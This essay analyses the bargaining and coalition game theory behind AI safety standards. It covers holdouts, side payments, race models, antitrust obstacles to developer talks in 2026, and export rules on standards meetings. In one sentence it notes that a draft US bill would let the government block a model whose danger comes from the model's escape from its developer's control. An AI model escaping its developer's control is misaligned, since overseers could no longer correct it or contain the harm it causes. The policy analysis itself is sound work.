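Many developers want access to large markets, so a government with a large market can offer easier entry to companies that follow its standard. Using exclusion as a punishment is more delicate. Urpelainen observes that states enforcing agreements on shared problems have rarely used measures such as trade sanctions, and usually respond to a breach by reducing their own cooperation on the same issue. Urpelainen argues that this is because sanctions make strong states even stronger. Weak states stay away from the talks because they foresee that strong states could use sanctions to enforce an exploitative deal. A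 powerful state may therefore attract more partners by giving up some of its threats.

A government can also promise not to close its market except under narrow conditions. Under a draft bill that Anthropic has sent to members of Congress, the US government could block a model only by asking a federal judge in Washington. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the danger would have to be imminent, predictable and likely to cost over $1 billion or kill or badly hurt more than 50 people. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The court's role makes the promise more believable, but the government would have less to threaten a developer with for ignoring a smaller danger.

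Computing power is the closest substitute for money that developers have, because almost all of them want more of it and a supplier can ration it precisely. A supplier can cut off rented capacity if the other side breaks the agreement, and a state that controls chip exports can use them as leverage. But extra compute also helps the recipient build more capable models, so supplying it may add to the risk that the standard is supposed to reduce. When one developer supplies another, the transfer may also raise the same antitrust concerns as cash, because the two are competitors.

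Early access to a model suits evaluators and governments better, since they mainly want to know what it can do. But the developer may not be able to keep its promise of access. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, Anthropic said that US export controls interrupted access to two of its models on 12 June 2026. The restrictions ended on 30 June and access returned the next day. A foreign government that had accepted model access in exchange for concessions would have to worry that either the US government or the developer could cut it off.

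**Legal protection.** Several US proposals combine new safety duties with relief from state laws. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, describes a House package that would require frontier developers to publish risk plans, report incidents and submit to outside review. The original draft would also override state laws on how companies build models, but the override would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it. The expiry date gives developers a reason to behave well, though it also makes the override worth less to them. Anthropic's bill has a similar combination of duties and relief.

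The negotiators often cannot deliver this kind of concession. Senators were negotiating a comparable deal in September 2026 when President Trump suggested that existing powers were enough. Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) describes the measure as unlikely to become law. A later Congress could also undo such a deal. In Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, a House Democrat proposes making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers.

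Relief from state law would also be incomplete. Mondaq's *The Trump AI National Policy Framework* notes that federal consumer protection, industry-specific rules and private lawsuits would all remain. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft could even leave developers more exposed to liability than before. It overrides some state rules, but Stone (2026), in *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability*, explains that it would also let people sue developers for negligence and, in some cases, without proving fault. A developer would be sensible to give such an offer little weight and ask for a weaker safety standard instead.

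**Linking several issues.** Two parties can reach a deal without payment if they care most about different issues. Suppose X values getting its way on reporting deadlines at 10 and on audits at 4, and Y values them at 4 and 10. Splitting the difference on each issue gives each party 7, while letting X decide the deadlines and Y decide the audits gives each 10. Where compromise on an issue is worth little to either party, as in Urpelainen's cases, splitting the difference would give each less than 7, making the trade more attractive.

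Urpelainen shows that the option of linking issues never makes either side worse off when only two states negotiate. With more states, this is certain only if they decide unanimously or if only one group is in a position to link issues. Otherwise, rival groups may put together competing packages and leave every state worse off. A dominant group that can already get its preferred standard will resist linkage, because the others could use it to build a coalition against that group.

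Larger packages also need approval from more people. If the House sponsors had filed their package as one bill, as many as eight committees would have had a claim to review it. According to Saxena, they split it to avoid this, and Representative Jay Obernolte, one of the sponsors, hoped to recombine the parts for a vote in December. In the meantime, nothing guarantees that a lawmaker who votes for one half of the bargain will get the other half.

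**Terms that depend on events.** Parties who disagree about the facts can also trade terms that depend on what happens. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) considers two parties, such as two nations, who may build an AI system together but expect different things to happen. He proves that an efficient plan for the system must, over time, give more priority to the party whose beliefs have predicted events better.

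Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 60% chance of a serious incident within two years, a developer thinks it is 10%, and they start with equal priority, a weight of 0.5 each. Each party's weight is then multiplied by the probability it gave to what happens. After an incident, the weights are 0.30 and 0.05, so the regulator has 86% of the priority. After two years without one, they are 0.20 and 0.45, so the developer has 69%. By its own forecast, each side expects about 64% of the priority, which both prefer to a fixed half.

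A standard could copy this with a clause that tightens the rules after a certain number of incidents and relaxes them otherwise. Critch's parties have an easier time because the machine they build carries out the deal. They also know each other's beliefs and still disagree, whereas a developer might only pretend to be confident. The clause would also give developers a reason not to report incidents, so the regulator would want someone else to count them.

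## How staying out of an agreement gives leverage

In the strictness example, the reluctant party could keep the standard close to its own ideal because the others needed its agreement. But many safety standards can take effect without every developer. A developer that stays out has no veto over the standard, yet it may be better off than the members because it benefits from their safety measures without having to adopt them. This gives every developer a reason to become a holdout, a party that hopes to gain by refusing to join.

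### Why outsiders change what a coalition is worth

The earlier tables give each coalition a single joint gain, regardless of what others do. Tulkens (2014), in *Internal vs. Core Coalitional Stability in the Environmental Externality Game*, points out that this ignores the parties outside the coalition. This omission is harmless only if the coalition's actions do not affect them, as in a simple market exchange.

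Safety standards affect developers that don't join them. A developer that stays out benefits from its rivals' safety work, and it may also release its models sooner and take customers from the members. But the members may instead persuade insurers or a government to shut it out of a market.

A complete table, which game theorists call a partition function, would list each coalition's gain for every way the remaining parties might group themselves. It quickly becomes unwieldy, since six parties can divide into groups in 203 ways. Most models therefore assume one particular response by the parties outside a coalition, and this assumption determines whether a general agreement can last. Chander and Tulkens (1994), in *The Core of an Economy With Multilateral Environmental Externalities*, describe choosing it as a problem that had long gone unsolved.

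### Six developers and one costly standard

Suppose six identical developers can each adopt a standard. An adopter loses 10, and its adoption gives every developer, including itself, a benefit of 3. With k adopters, each adopter has a net gain of 3k − 10 and each outsider gains 3k.

| Adopters | Gain of each adopter | Gain of each outsider | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | 9 | 24 |
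| 4 | 2 | 12 | 32 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 40 |
| 6 | 8 | – | 48 |

Adopting the standard costs a developer 10 and brings it a benefit of only 3, so without an agreement nobody adopts. A group that decides together also counts the benefit of 3 to each of its other members. Three members would get back only 9 for every 10 they spent, so they would drop the standard. Four members get back 12, so they adopt it and gain 2 each.

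Four adopters form a stable group. If one left, the other three would stop following the standard, and the leaver would get 0 instead of 2. A fifth developer has no reason to join, because it already gets 12 as an outsider and would get only 5 as a member. Larger groups are unstable. In the full group of six, each member gets 8 but could get 15 by leaving if the other five kept following the standard.

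Making the standard more effective can reduce the number of developers who adopt it. If each adoption gave everyone 4 instead of 3, three adopters would be enough to make the standard worthwhile, and the other three developers would stay out. If each adoption gave everyone only 1.8, the standard would be worthwhile only if all six adopted it. Any developer would then be worse off if it left, but each would gain just 0.8 from the agreement.

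This reasoning comes from the economist Scott Barrett's work on environmental treaties. No court can force a state to keep such a treaty, so it has to be self-enforcing, meaning no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. A paper published by the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, applies Barrett's model to ten identical countries that choose how much pollution to cut. Only three sign the treaty. They gain more than they would without it, but the seven outsiders gain more still, and the treaty achieves about 12% of what full cooperation would.

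The three stay together because the remaining members would cut pollution less if one left. When many countries share a resource, one departure makes little difference to the rest, so their response is too mild to deter anyone. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) reaches the same pessimistic conclusion with a second model, in which countries meet repeatedly and cannot rely on punishments they would later prefer to cancel.

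The number three depends on how costs and benefits rise with effort. In other versions of the model in the FAO paper, anywhere from none to all of the countries sign. But when there are many countries, nearly all sign only if cooperation would achieve little.

### Who gets to stay outside

All six developers would like to be one of the two outsiders, and nothing in the example determines which two succeed. Those who can commit first to staying out have the bargaining power. Once two developers have done so, each of the other four can either join and get 2, or refuse and get 0 because the standard collapses. If a third makes the same commitment before learning of the first two, everyone gets 0. DiGiovanni models this danger of incompatible commitments.

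A company might commit to staying out by signing contracts that require early releases. A government might pass a law that bars its companies from joining. A party can also make itself unreachable. Chander and Tulkens (2006), in *Cooperation, Stability and Self-Enforcement in International Environmental Agreements*, discuss a model by the economist Eric Maskin in which any party may break off communication with others, and an agreement that includes everyone does not form. They object that the assumption about communication already contains the conclusion, and report that Maskin accepts that an agreement including everyone would form without that assumption.

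Under the Myerson value, a party without links gets nothing, because it needs a deal to gain anything. In Maskin's model, the gains from a deal can reach everyone, so being cut off can be an advantage. If five developers adopt the standard anyway, the sixth gets 15 without speaking to any of them.

The advantage is greater if the others can pay the holdout to join. Suppose five developers have irrevocably adopted the standard and the sixth has not. If the sixth joins, it loses 7 and the other five gain 15 between them, a net gain of 8. The Nash solution splits this equally between the holdout and the five as a group, which requires the five to pay the holdout 11. The holdout ends up with 19 and the others with 5.8 each.

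Paying everyone to join would not work, because each of the six could claim the 15 it would get as the only outsider. These claims would total 90, but universal adoption is worth only 48. A group that pays one holdout therefore has to convince its own members that it will not pay the next one.

### What the others do when someone leaves

Chander and Tulkens reach the opposite conclusion from Barrett because they make a different assumption about how the others respond to a member leaving. In Barrett's model, the remaining members stay together and adjust their efforts. Chander and Tulkens assume that they stop cooperating and each act in their own interest. A developer that left the full agreement would then get 0 instead of 15, because none of the other five would adopt the standard alone. All six therefore stay and gain 8 each. Leaving as a group would not help either, since even five developers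 who left together would get only 5 each.

A division that no group can improve on by leaving is in the *core* of the game, and Chander and Tulkens call their version the gamma-core. Being in the core does not determine how much each party gets. With side payments, one developer could take 23 and leave the other five with 5 each, and still no group would do better on its own. For pollution, Chander and Tulkens propose a division in which the countries that suffer from it pay the polluters exactly the cost of cutting back and keep the whole surplus. Chander and Tulkens acknowledge that polluters with more bargaining power could get a better division within the core.

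Barrett does not find the threat to end all cooperation credible. If one of the six leaves, the other five can still gain 5 each by continuing to cooperate, and nothing by stopping. Chander and Tulkens reply that parties who look further ahead would stop, because the threat brings the defector back. Chander (2003) defends this in *The Gamma-Core and Coalition Formation* with a model in which coalitions can break up and merge again, and care only about the final outcome.

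If the payoffs in the example are yearly, five developers who suspended the standard for a year would lose 5 each. Once the sixth returned, each would gain 8 a year instead of 5, which would make up the loss within two years. But they would have to be confident that the sixth would return, and they would spend the year without the protection the standard gives them.

Chander and Tulkens concede that the others may reasonably tolerate a defector whose role is small. For AI, this suggests that the others' response depends on the standard as well as on who leaves. An agreement to hold back a dangerous capability would probably collapse if a leading developer left, because its members would fear falling behind. Developers who share a method for testing models would have little reason to abandon it if one of them stopped using it. Kóczy (2002), in *The Core in the Presence of Externalities*, assumes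 neither response in advance and lets the remaining parties play a similar game among themselves. If the five remaining parties in the example applied Barrett's test, one more would leave and the other four would stay. The first to leave would get 12, still more than 8.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) applies the threat of a breakdown to AI. In its model, two firms choose how fast to develop, and a disaster would permanently end both firms' profits. The risk depends on how far the leading firm's capabilities exceed a safety threshold that rises at a fixed speed. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium. When it is intermediate, the firms may either race or hold back, and the prospect of a renewed race can keep both from speeding up. When it is high, permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm does better by slowing down even if its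 rival does not.

The threat is weaker if a firm can hide its progress for a while, since it can then build a lead before its rival reacts. The model also leaves out Barrett's problem because it has only two firms, so when one defects, there is no group left that might carry on without it.

An experiment suggests that people tend to answer one unsafe choice with another. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) describes pairs of participants who repeatedly chose between safe development and an unsafe kind that was 50% faster and paid more immediately. The unsafe choice also raised a participant's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Participants were more likely to choose the unsafe option if their opponent had just done so or if they had fallen behind. They behaved much the same whether the maximum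 risk was 60% or 90%.

These last two patterns come from exploratory analyses, because the data did not support the researchers' preregistered hypotheses. The setback also harmed only the person who took the risk, so the experiment shows how people respond to a rival who gets ahead but reveals little about free riding on safety.

Parties can also write Chander and Tulkens's assumption into the agreement, so that the standard takes effect only when all six have signed and lapses when anyone leaves. A defector then gets 0, but every party has a veto, and the most reluctant one can again dilute the text. A condition that names one party gives that party even more power. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers a treaty that would restrict AI development until states set up a joint global project. If the treaty could end only once a particular state had joined the project,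 that state would have considerable influence over how long the restrictions lasted.

### Making it costly to stay outside

The members can also threaten to penalise outsiders. In the example, a developer that leaves the full agreement gets 15 instead of 8, so a penalty of 7 is just enough to keep all six in. A developer also loses 7 on net by adopting the standard, 10 minus the 3 it gets back from its own adoption, so with any larger penalty, adopting is the better choice however many others adopt.

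A smaller penalty would not increase membership in this example. With a penalty of 6, a developer that left the full agreement would still get 9, and the group would shrink back to four. The standard burdens some real developers more than others, so gradually raising the penalty would bring them in one at a time, starting with the least burdened.

A penalty that works never has to be imposed, but the members must be willing to impose it. Suppose each of the five members gains 5 from the standard and would lose 1 by refusing to deal with an outsider. Each would still keep 4 after imposing the penalty, but would lose all 5 if they abandoned the standard. The threat of a penalty is therefore more credible than the threat of a complete breakdown.

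The penalty has to be much larger if outsiders also take customers from adopters. Suppose each outsider takes business worth 2 from every adopter. Four adopters would then have a net loss of 2 each, so they would abandon the agreement. Five would still gain 3 each, while the one outsider would get 25. The agreement can therefore survive only one holdout, but holding out is worth twice as much as before, and it would take a penalty of 17 to make the holdout join.

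In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates which of these two effects contributes more to an AI race. In the model, three developers compete for a commercial prize, and a catastrophe caused by any of them would destroy what all of them hope to gain. Each developer therefore bears only part of the danger it creates by moving fast. The modeled chance of catastrophe is 75% when the developers race and about 4% under a common rule on how much computing power goes to research.

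Gan calculates how much of this gap would close if there were no contest for the prize, and how much if each developer counted the danger to everyone. The answer depends on which change comes first. When Gan averages over both orders, much as in the Shapley value, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%. The scenario is illustrative, but these results suggest that an agreement that only shares the cost of safety would leave much of the problem in place. When one developer slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way. Gan also points out that the White House accord, which Meta signed, sets no penalties and does not limit speed.

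Mandatory insurance could penalize developers that reject shared safety standards. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that self-interested developers will take too little care because one company's carelessness could devastate the whole industry. If the law required developers to buy insurance, insurers could set safety conditions that a company could not avoid by staying out of a voluntary agreement. Government approval could also protect this cooperation from antitrust law. Developers might earn more, too, because an accident that destroyed public trust would be less likely.

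For states, the closest equivalent is a restriction on trade. Barrett (2008) accepts in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that trade restrictions could enforce participation in a climate treaty, but warns that strong ones may lack credibility and legitimacy. A country that depends on a holdout's chips or models would find it expensive to cut off trade, and the holdout would know this.

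### Races on networks of firms

In a larger industry, each firm may compete with only some of the others. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) simulated populations of 100 to about 1,000 firms on different networks. A link between two firms means that they compete and can copy each other, not that they can negotiate.

Each firm either always follows safety precautions or never does. Precautions cost a firm money and slow it down. The first firm to finish wins a large prize, but a firm that ignored safety may suffer a disaster and lose everything. After each round, one firm compares its total payoff with that of a random neighbour, and the better the neighbour has done, the more likely the firm is to copy it.

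If every firm competes with every other and unsafe firms are 1.5 times as fast, unsafe development spreads in short races when the chance of disaster is between 33% and 78%, even though safe development would be better for the group. Arranging the firms on a regular grid changes little. On uneven networks, where a few firms have many links and most have few, unsafe development becomes much less common, but the problem remains.

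Well-connected firms lean towards safety in short races, and their neighbours copy them. The effect is stronger if some of the well-connected firms are committed to safety whatever happens. In long races, one committed firm in the best-connected position usually made the whole population safe, even where more risk-taking would have been better for everyone. A regulator that can persuade only a few companies should therefore start with those that many others compete with and imitate. By the same logic, a holdout does more harm if it has many links.

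Several assumptions limit what this implies for frontier AI. In the model, a disaster harms only the firms that took the risk, so no firm benefits from another's precautions. The firms do not bargain or make their safety conditional on a rival's. Well-connected firms also earn more because they take part in more races, and when Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each firm's payoff by its number of links, the benefit of uneven networks almost disappeared. Frontier AI also has only a handful of developers, far fewer than the model's population of 1,000.

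### When a rule covers only downstream firms

A developer can also be outside a standard because the rule never covered it. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a developer that builds a general-purpose AI system and a downstream firm that adapts it for a particular use. The developer invests in safety first, and the downstream firm can then add more. In the simplest version, their joint revenue equals the final safety level, and whichever company raises safety by x pays x². The table assumes that they share the revenue equally.

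| Minimum safety level | Developer adds | Downstream firm adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Downstream firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.49 for the downstream firm only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the downstream firm | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Without any rule, the developer and the downstream firm both contribute, and safety reaches 0.50. Setting a minimum of 0.49 for the downstream firm makes the product slightly less safe, even though the product already exceeds that minimum. The developer now knows that the downstream firm must reach 0.49 by itself if necessary, so the developer stops investing, and the downstream firm barely breaks even.

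Laufer and colleagues prove that in this version some weak minimum has this effect however the two share the revenue, as long as both get something. A minimum at or above the safety level they would have reached without it cannot have this effect. When suitable minimums bind both, each can invest more without worrying that the other will cut back, and both earn more than they would without regulation.

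A developer may therefore have a reason to support weak rules for the companies that build on its models. This conclusion assumes that a downstream firm can make up for any safety work the developer leaves undone. That assumption is plausible for a chatbot's medical advice, which a company can test and restrict for its own patients. It is much less plausible for dangerous knowledge inside the AI model, where a downstream firm may be unable to meet the requirement however much it spends.

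## When talks are costly or forbidden

In most of the models above, a link between two parties either exists or does not, and using it costs nothing. Real contacts take staff and money to maintain, and the law forbids some of them. These costs and bans affect bargaining power mainly by determining which links exist. They also determine how long an intermediary can stay between two parties who would rather deal directly.

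### Which links are worth their cost

In *A Strategic Model of Social and Economic Networks* (1996), Matthew Jackson and Asher Wolinsky proposed a test for whether a network will last. A network is *pairwise stable* if no party would gain by cutting one of its links and no two unlinked parties would both gain by adding one. The test assumes that either party can end a link alone but both must agree to form one.

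If links are free, the line A–B–C from the running example fails this test. A direct link between A and C would give each of them 5 more and B 10 less, so A and C would open it. Nobody would then want to cut a link, because doing so would lower their own payoff from 40 to 35.

Suppose the new link costs A and C 3 each. They still gain 2 each by opening it, but the link produces nothing for the group as a whole, which loses the 6 spent on it. B would lose 10, so it has a strong reason to obstruct the link, and it only needs one of them to refuse. B could pay A to do so. By refusing, A gives up its own gain of 2 and at most another 2 that C might offer to change A's mind, so B can offer slightly more than 4 and still be almost 6 better off than if the link opened. If B can't pay, it can try to make the link more expensive, for instance by swearing each developer to secrecy about everything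 said so far, so that A and C would have to start from nothing.

The same reasoning applies to the other links if they also cost something. The table assumes that every link costs the same amount to each of the two parties it connects.

| Cost per link to each party | What lasts | Example of payoffs after costs |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | All three linked | At a cost of 3: 34 each |
| 5 to 15 | A line | At 10: 30 in the middle, 25 at each end |
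| 15 to 25 | A line, or no links at all | At 20: 10 in the middle, 15 at each end |
| 25 to 30 | No links, although a line would be worth its total cost | At 27, a line would give −4 in the middle and 8 at each end |
| Above 30 | No links | 0 each |

Once a link costs more than 15, B, the party in the middle, does worse than the others because it pays for two links. The first link brings the two parties only 15 each, so at a cost of 20 no pair will open it, even though all three would gain from a complete line. At a cost of 27, B loses by staying in the line but would lose even more with only one link, so the line formally passes Jackson and Wolinsky's test. But the test only covers dropping one link at a time, and B would drop both. A and C could keep B in place by paying it 4 out of their combined 16. A government that hosts talks between two rivals may likewise need a subsidy rather than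 have any power to exploit.

Jackson and Wolinsky found a similar problem in a model without bargaining, where contact is valuable in itself. A star network, in which one party is linked to all the others, can produce the most total value and still be unstable because the central party has to maintain every link.

Who pays for a link also matters. In *Bargaining in Global Communication Networks*, the party that proposes a link pays its whole cost, and the other party always accepts. On the three-party line, A would propose a link to C if it cost less than about 4 of the 100 at stake, because the link would raise A's expected share from 29% to 33%. The networks that last under these rules can be strongly hierarchical, meaning that each party's contacts are also contacts of every better-connected party.

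Some parties may choose to go through an intermediary even if links cost almost nothing. *Bargaining in endogenous trading networks* (Bedayo, Mauleon and Vannetelbosch, 2016) studies deals that pass along a chain. At each step, one party chooses its next partner, bargains with it for a share and leaves. If all parties are equally patient, they all link to each other to avoid sharing with intermediaries. But if some are more impatient, the impatient parties all link to each other, and each patient party links to only one of them.

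Parties prefer to bargain with an impatient partner because it concedes more. If delay hurts the partner three times as much as it hurts the party choosing, the chooser gets 75% of what the two are dividing, instead of the 50% it would get from an equally patient partner. An impatient party can therefore end up at the centre of the talks because others gain more by bargaining with it. A government that needs results before its year as G20 president ends might attract many negotiators for this reason.

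### Costs that come before the bargaining

The economists Luca Anderlini and Leonardo Felli studied what happens when parties must spend something before they can negotiate. Suppose a deal is worth 100 and each party must first spend 25, perhaps on experts and a legal review of what it may disclose. Both expect an 80–20 split. The deal would cover both costs and leave 50, but the weaker party would spend 25 to get 20, so it stays away. The stronger party then misses out on a gain of 55.

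Both parties have already spent the money when they sit down, so the costs do not correct the split. The weaker party cannot hold out for the 25 it needs, because by then accepting 20 is better than leaving with nothing. Any split between 25–75 and 75–25 would persuade both parties to attend. The stronger party would therefore gain if it could commit in advance to taking only 70, for example by accepting a neutral chair or publishing its terms.

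The stronger party could also pay the weaker party to come, since it has 55 to gain and the weaker party needs only a little over 5. But if it promises the money for later, it can break that promise once the weaker party has spent its 25. If it pays in advance, the weaker party can keep the money and stay at home. Paying for the weaker party's experts or travel directly avoids both problems, though experts may be reluctant to contradict whoever pays them.

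*Transaction Costs and the Robustness of the Coase Theorem* (Anderlini and Felli, 2006) raises the deeper objection that the parties must negotiate this payment too, and those talks have their own entry costs. The seriousness of the objection depends on the size of these new costs. If the parties held a preliminary meeting to divide the remaining 50 and again expected an 80–20 split, the weaker party would get 10. It would attend if the meeting cost it 3 but not if it cost 12. The objection matters little when the parties only need a phone call about travel expenses, but much more when they are two companies whose lawyers advise against any contact.

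An even split does not guarantee a deal either. In Anderlini and Felli's *Costly Bargaining and Renegotiation* (2001), the parties have to pay for each round of talks, and there is always an equilibrium in which they never agree, however small the cost. Neither side wants to pay for a meeting if it expects the other not to turn up. A fixed calendar of meetings may help simply by leading each side to expect the other to attend.

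### What makes talks expensive

**Staff and expertise.** A standards meeting requires people who understand both the models and the drafting, and a small company needs about as many of them as a large one. The burden therefore falls most heavily on small states and new companies, and it is also the easiest cost for someone else to cover.

A developer that discusses where to put a risk threshold may reveal what its unreleased models can do. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes a partial remedy in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Outside evaluators would get lasting access to each company, much like an employee's, to check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Rivals could then rely on the evaluators' findings without seeing each other's work. Such an intermediary is useful even if the developers can talk freely, but only if they all trust it.

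Parties often do not know how badly the other side needs a deal. Bedayo and colleagues find that bargaining can then take a long time, because each party may hold out to seem more patient than it is. A chain of intermediaries makes this worse, since every step can add delay. In their model, parties may open extra links to shorten the chain, which weakens the intermediaries.

A negotiator may lose support at home just by talking to a rival or asking for a concession. In a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, told Anthropic and OpenAI that they were free to slow down by themselves, but warned that demanding their preferred regulation in return would look like blackmail. According to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*, lawmakers and smaller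 technology companies worried that letting the largest developers coordinate would strengthen those developers' position. Money cannot easily make up for lost support, and a secret payment would increase suspicion.

The law can make talks more expensive than any of these, and it often affects some subjects or some partners far more than others.

### Antitrust law and the safety talks of 2026

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements outright, including those between competitors simply to restrict output. They judge most others by the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harms.

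An agreement to develop AI more slowly could violate antitrust law. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the US law firm Holland & Knight, a court might treat it as a restriction on output, and a safety justification would then be unlikely to save it. The Supreme Court rejected a safety defence in 1978, when a society of engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous work. A court would look much more favourably on developers who jointly funded safety research and each set their own timetable.

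By mid-September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been discussing AI risks for several weeks. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that they had also begun talks about a joint standards body by then. On 12 September, Amodei called for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development. He noted that some of this would be legally difficult unless the government helped, either by mediating or by granting a narrow antitrust waiver.

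*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that two days later Sam Altman said OpenAI did not have to wait for an exemption or new legislation, and would not. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, then confirmed the talks and compared them to how airlines cooperate on safety.

If developers cannot coordinate without a waiver, the government can ask for something in return for granting one. A developer willing to coordinate without one weakens the government's bargaining position but takes on more legal risk.

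The Justice Department neither offered a waiver nor told the companies to stop. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports that Omeed Assefi, then the acting head of the department's antitrust division, had said in April that he was open to creative solutions but would crack down on unlawful collaboration. *US Weighs Antitrust Guidance on AI Safety, Top DOJ Official Says* (Nylen, 2026) reports that Stanley Woodward, the department's third-ranking official, said on 17 September that the department was considering updating its guidance on cybersecurity cooperation. Woodward offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern and said that none had asked for a meeting.

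This is hard to reconcile with Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, which reports that AI companies approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption. The companies may have approached other agencies, or approached the department only later. The Federal Trade Commission, which also enforces competition law, was less receptive. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, said the companies were asking for barriers that would protect them from challengers.

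Under the existing guidance, which dates from 2014, sharing technical information about cyber threats is unlikely to cause antitrust problems as long as companies stay away from prices, output and business plans (Mondaq, *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*). By analogy, developers could probably warn each other about a vulnerability or a dangerous form of misuse, but discussing release dates, training budgets or the pace of progress would be much riskier. The network models do not allow for a link between two competitors that is open for some topics and nearly closed for others. The link is most open for incident reporting and most closed for an agreement to slow down, which is the standard for which developers most need assurances from each other.

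Guidance also protects companies less than an exemption would. It indicates when federal agencies are likely to act, but private parties and state governments can still sue. On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, accusing them of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. The consumers want an injunction and triple damages.

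The consumers' complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and press reports. According to Stan, it treats Amodei's essay as the offer and the response to it as the acceptance. It presents the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the decision to go ahead without one as evidence of intent. The complaint does not allege that the safety concerns are fake. Whatever the court decides, the case has made it riskier to ask what is allowed. It also discourages companies from holding such talks in public, where others could see what they were agreeing to.

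Most antitrust specialists still seem to oppose an exemption. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business association, asked a group of them about agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. The most common answer was that Congress should not create an exemption but guidance would help, for instance through a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a specific plan. One contributor said industries had long used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Another preferred regulation in advance because the developers' own incentives had not kept the risks down.

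State enforcers are wary too. Mondaq's *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities For Competitor Collaborations* reports that the attorneys general of 11 states and the District of Columbia oppose exceptions for particular industries. The federal agencies withdrew their general guidance on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, so companies have had less help in judging what is allowed.

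Felstead (2026) argued in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, months before the lawsuit, that policymakers already had the tools to relieve developers' fear of liability. But some of the existing protection has large gaps. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act limits damages for registered joint research to the actual loss, instead of triple that amount. It gives similar protection to standards organisations, but not to the companies that take part in them.

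Developers also cannot avoid antitrust liability by passing messages through someone else, because US courts can treat competitors who coordinate through a common supplier or customer as having made an agreement among themselves. A regulator is a better intermediary because it can listen to each developer separately and then impose a rule, without the developers having to promise each other anything. Antitrust law therefore tends to move bargaining power from the developers to the government if the government wants to regulate. If it does not, the developers may be left with neither an agreement nor a rule.

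### When US companies held back because of Huawei

An export rule can stop parties from talking just as effectively, and sometimes it harms the side it is meant to protect. In May 2019, the US Commerce Department added Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications equipment maker, to its Entity List. US companies need a licence to supply listed organisations with goods, software or technology covered by US export rules. Technical information can count as technology, and engineers exchange a lot of it when they write standards.

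Huawei was among the most active participants in the bodies developing standards for 5G mobile networks. US companies were unsure whether explaining a proposal in a meeting that Huawei attended might be an illegal export. The Commerce Department at first included work on 5G standards in a temporary licence, but removed that work in August 2019 and published an opinion on what companies could do instead. Many companies remained uncertain, and some US engineers stopped engaging with Huawei in standards meetings. The engineering association IEEE barred Huawei employees from reviewing papers, but lifted the ban within days, after the department clarified the rules.

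The listing did not remove Huawei from the standards bodies, so Huawei could keep talking to everyone else. By 2020, US industry representatives and a group of senators were warning that Huawei had gained influence because Americans were holding back, and they wanted the rules changed. It is hard to measure how much any particular standard would have differed if Americans had not held back, but Myerson's model of conferences illustrates the basic problem. Suppose A, B and C can meet only as a group, and A's lawyers keep it away whenever C attends. B and C can still cooperate and get 15 each, while A gets nothing. If A could talk to B separately, it would get 35 without speaking to C.

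In June 2020, the Commerce Department allowed US companies to share certain technology with Huawei without a licence if they did so to help develop a standard in a standards organisation. The exception covered technology subject to only the lightest export controls. It applied only to Huawei and its affiliates, although the United States had by then added several Chinese AI companies, including SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek, to its Entity List. US companies remained unsure what they could share with those companies in standards meetings until September 2022, when the department extended the exception to every organisation on the list and to some software.

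It took more than three years to clear up a misunderstanding about what engineers could say in a meeting, even though the US government wanted its own companies to take part. Companies need clear permission before talks start, because those that stay away out of caution may be absent when the others settle the main design choices.

The 2022 exception became more relevant to frontier AI in January 2025, when the United States added Zhipu, a Chinese developer of large language models, to its Entity List. A US developer that wants to discuss testing methods with Zhipu faces less legal risk in a standards organisation than in a private meeting, because the exception does not cover private meetings. The US developer could also publish its method. Export rules generally do not restrict public information, so Zhipu could then adopt the method without any talks.

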